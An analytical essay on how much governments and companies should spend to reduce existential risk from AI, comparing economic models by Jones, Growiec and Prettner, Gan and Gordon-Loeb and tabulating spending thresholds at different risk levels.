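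The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, while a country that pays for AI safety research protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing. She therefore looked at what governments spend on asteroid defence, which also protects countries that don't pay for it. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent up to $3 billion and halved the risk of a devastating strike, which lowers each American's chance of dying that way over ten years by about 0.0012 percentage points. That comes to about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life ten years from now. At that price, the same AI risk would justify a tenth as much spending.

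Americans seem to care about asteroids, since only 9% in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Her figure is probably a better guide to what governments will pay than to what they should pay, since neglecting one danger doesn't justify neglecting another.

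### Jones's model and a problem with it

Paying $100,000 makes sense only if it removes the whole risk. Jones therefore built a model in which money removes part of it. A typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

The first term is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption now. In the second, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best amount, the last dollar does equal good in either use, and Jones shows that this means:

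spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by a year's consumption, or about 180. Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers low, and a risk of 1%. The product of these three numbers is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

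In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones's baseline assumes that the starting risk is 1%, that the danger arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation.

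Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main assumptions, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a starting risk of 0.1% is low enough to make the best amount zero.

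The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would think 95% of the simulations started with too high a risk.

The March 2025 version of the model also appears to contain a mistake. In the baseline, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, or about $134,000 each, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If both calculations used ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Far fewer than 65% of the simulations would then justify spending 1% of GDP.

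The abstract of the published version still says that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right, since the simple calculation doesn't depend on the model. But the model is weak evidence for figures like 8% or 16% of GDP.

### Why a tenth of consumption is not a research budget

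Growiec and Prettner reach even higher figures by asking a different question. In their scenario, AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy and consumption is growing by 5% to 40% a year. A well-meaning planner can either accept some risk of extinction or eliminate it by giving up a fixed share of everyone's consumption every year, forever.

In their low-risk case, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies at the moment of takeover and, if people survive that, a 1% chance that everyone dies 50 years later. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, as they assume, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to remove both risks. If consumption grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the planner would give up 25%.

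These payments are easier to bear than they sound. When consumption grows that fast, giving up a quarter of it leaves people at most about a year behind where they would have been. In return, they keep a future of very rapid growth.

But the planner is paying to eliminate the risk completely, which no real spending can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner's calculation doesn't include how much research the money would fund or how much that research would lower the risk. If a research programme were sure to remove a tenth of the danger, the planner in the 25% case would pay about 3% of consumption for it, and less if the programme might fail. Their conclusion that the world invests far too little in safety research therefore needs a further claim about how well the research works.

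They also say that even Yann LeCun's low estimates would justify paying 10%. That claim is too strong, because the two 1% chances apply only if AI takes over, which LeCun thinks is very unlikely. In their own numerical example of his position, the overall risk is about 0.01%.

The risk the planner would accept in exchange for the growth still depends on how much people value extreme wealth. With the same 30% growth and 3% discounting, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. That limit drops to 0.28% if extra wealth loses its value somewhat faster, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic.

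### What more safety compute might achieve

Gan connects safety work to risk, but measures that work in computing power, not dollars. The model covers an 18-month period in which a company's AI keeps getting better at AI research. At the start, half of the company's compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later month less dangerous, so work done early protects people for longer.

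If the company moves compute from customers to safety and does much of the extra safety work early, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

The 75% and 25% risk figures are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and added the 25% as a lower case. He also assumed that safety research is productive enough for a year's pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If researchers would learn little in that year, the same transfer of compute would have a much smaller benefit. The results therefore depend on a fairly optimistic view of safety research and are not evidence that this view is right.

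The model is more useful for thinking about diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example when a company studies models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and tripling it by a little over a third. If this is roughly right, a company that keeps a promise to triple its safety compute will get much less than three times as much safety.

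### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Everything so far depends on this number. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum post about Jones's paper, asked what Jones had assumed about the number. The commenter suspected that reducing the risk is hard, because many people trying to reduce it accuse one another of making it worse.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, is more pessimistic. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and he doesn't expect that to happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, a large research budget would reduce the risk very little. But the incidents of 2026 suggest that some useful measures, such as better sandboxes and a working kill switch, cost much less than a slowdown.

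Cheap measures like these matter because the first few billion dollars may do far more good than the next hundred billion. Suppose that the risk is 1%, and that each tenfold increase in American spending removes another twentieth of it. At $10 million for each of 340 million American lives, removing a twentieth of the risk is worth $85 billion a year over 20 years. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion a year costs $9 billion, far less than the benefit. Raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion costs another $90 billion, slightly more than the same benefit is worth. The best budget under these assumptions is about $37 billion a year, which is well below 1% of GDP but still many times what philanthropists give.

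A sudden increase would also be hard to spend well because there are too few trained researchers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. The number has certainly grown, but if a researcher costs $1 million a year including computing, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 of them. Much of the money would probably go to higher salaries, or to ordinary AI research relabeled as safety work. Increasing the budget over several years would waste less, since universities would have time to train people. Money for computing and secure hardware could be spent sooner.

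Some safety research may increase the risk by helping companies build stronger models sooner. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of removing a twentieth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a twentieth. On average it removes only a hundredth, and its value in the example falls from $85 billion a year to $17 billion. Funders could avoid some of this loss by choosing work that does little to improve capabilities. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that safety and capabilities work can be separated in practice, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. In that case, the cost of safety work includes whatever people lose when useful AI arrives later.

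The money could also do good elsewhere. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, so 1% for AI safety would be an effort of similar size. Philanthropists have stronger alternatives. The best health charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion might save 200,000 people. To save as many people on average, counting only the eight billion alive today, $1 billion of safety research would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. That seems possible if the risk is 1%, because the research would have to remove only a four-hundredth of it, but it would be much harder if the risk is 0.01%, because the research would have to remove a quarter.

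### A rule from information security

Companies face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how much to spend protecting their data. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, a company should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss. If a company has a 20% chance of a break-in that would cost it $10 million, its expected loss is $2 million, and it should spend at most about $740,000 to prevent it.

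This is because security has diminishing returns. In one simple case, each dollar removes the same small fraction *k* of whatever risk remains. If the expected loss without any spending is *L*, the best amount to spend, as a share of that loss, is ln(*kL*) ÷ (*kL*). This share is never higher than 1/*e*, or about 37%, however effective the spending is. When *kL* is below 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, so the company should spend nothing.

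Jones assumes the same kind of curve for the part of the risk that money can remove. In his baseline, that part is 0.5%, and removing it is worth $50,000 per person. The rule therefore limits spending to about $18,000 per person, or roughly 2% of GDP a year for ten years. His answer of 15.8% is about seven times that limit, which is another sign that something is wrong with the model.

The rule doesn't hold for every curve. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper by Gordon, Loeb and a co-author, reports that mathematicians have extended it to many more cases but that it fails in others. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Jan Willemson found curves that satisfy all the original conditions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he found others that justify spending almost 100%.

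AI safety could be one of these exceptions. As the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2024) explains, Gordon and Loeb assume that perfect security is impossible. Willemson objects that enough money can remove some threats completely. If alignment has a definite solution, half a solution might be worth almost nothing. Suppose researchers must spend $80 billion to remove an expected loss of $100 billion. Society should then spend the $80 billion, more than twice what the rule allows. If safety instead consists of many separate precautions, each a little less useful than the last, the rule is more likely to hold.

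Gordon and Loeb's original rule also considers only the company's own losses, so a company that follows it correctly can still spend far too little. In the earlier example, the company would bear only a tenth of the damage from an accident. Its own expected loss is $40 million, so the rule would limit its spending to about $15 million. Counting the expected loss to everyone, which is $400 million, would raise the limit to about $147 million.

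Nobody knows the expected loss, so the rule can't be used to set a safety budget. But it is a useful check on very large proposals. Anyone who proposes spending more than about a third of the expected loss should be able to explain why the returns don't diminish in the usual way.

### Where the disagreement changes the answer

The table applies Jones's simple calculation to three levels of risk. It shows the most the United States should spend each year for 20 years if each life is valued at $10 million and the spending removes only part of the risk.

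| Chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years | To remove half of the risk | To remove a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% of GDP ($850 billion) | 0.59% of GDP ($170 billion) |
| 0.1% | 0.29% of GDP ($85 billion) | 0.059% of GDP ($17 billion) |
| 0.01% | 0.029% of GDP ($8.5 billion) | 0.0059% of GDP ($1.7 billion) |

Each sum is the value of a reduction in risk, and achieving that reduction might cost much less or much more. The largest sum is 500 times the smallest, and experts disagree even more widely than that, because some think the research would remove far less than a tenth of the risk.

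The table stops at 1% because the method doesn't work for much larger risks. In the 2023 forecasting project, the typical concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Treating that as a 20% chance of death within 20 years would justify spending $100,000 per person per year, which is more than the country produces per person. The $10 million figure is based on how people deal with small risks, and nobody can pay more than they have. For someone that worried, safety spending is limited in practice by how much money researchers can use well, and the more important question is whether to keep building the systems at all.

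One way to judge a safety budget is to calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. A US programme costing $10 billion a year for 20 years would have to remove about 0.6% of a 1% risk, 6% of a 0.1% risk or 59% of a 0.01% risk. Counting lives in other countries would lower these thresholds.

The typical sceptic in the forecasting project put the risk at about 0.1%. They could reasonably support or reject the $10 billion programme, depending on whether they thought the research was any good. Someone who put the risk at 0.01% would need to believe that the programme could remove most of the danger to support it, so they should probably prefer a much smaller one. Someone who put the risk at 1% would have a good reason to vote for the programme even if they had serious doubts about safety research.
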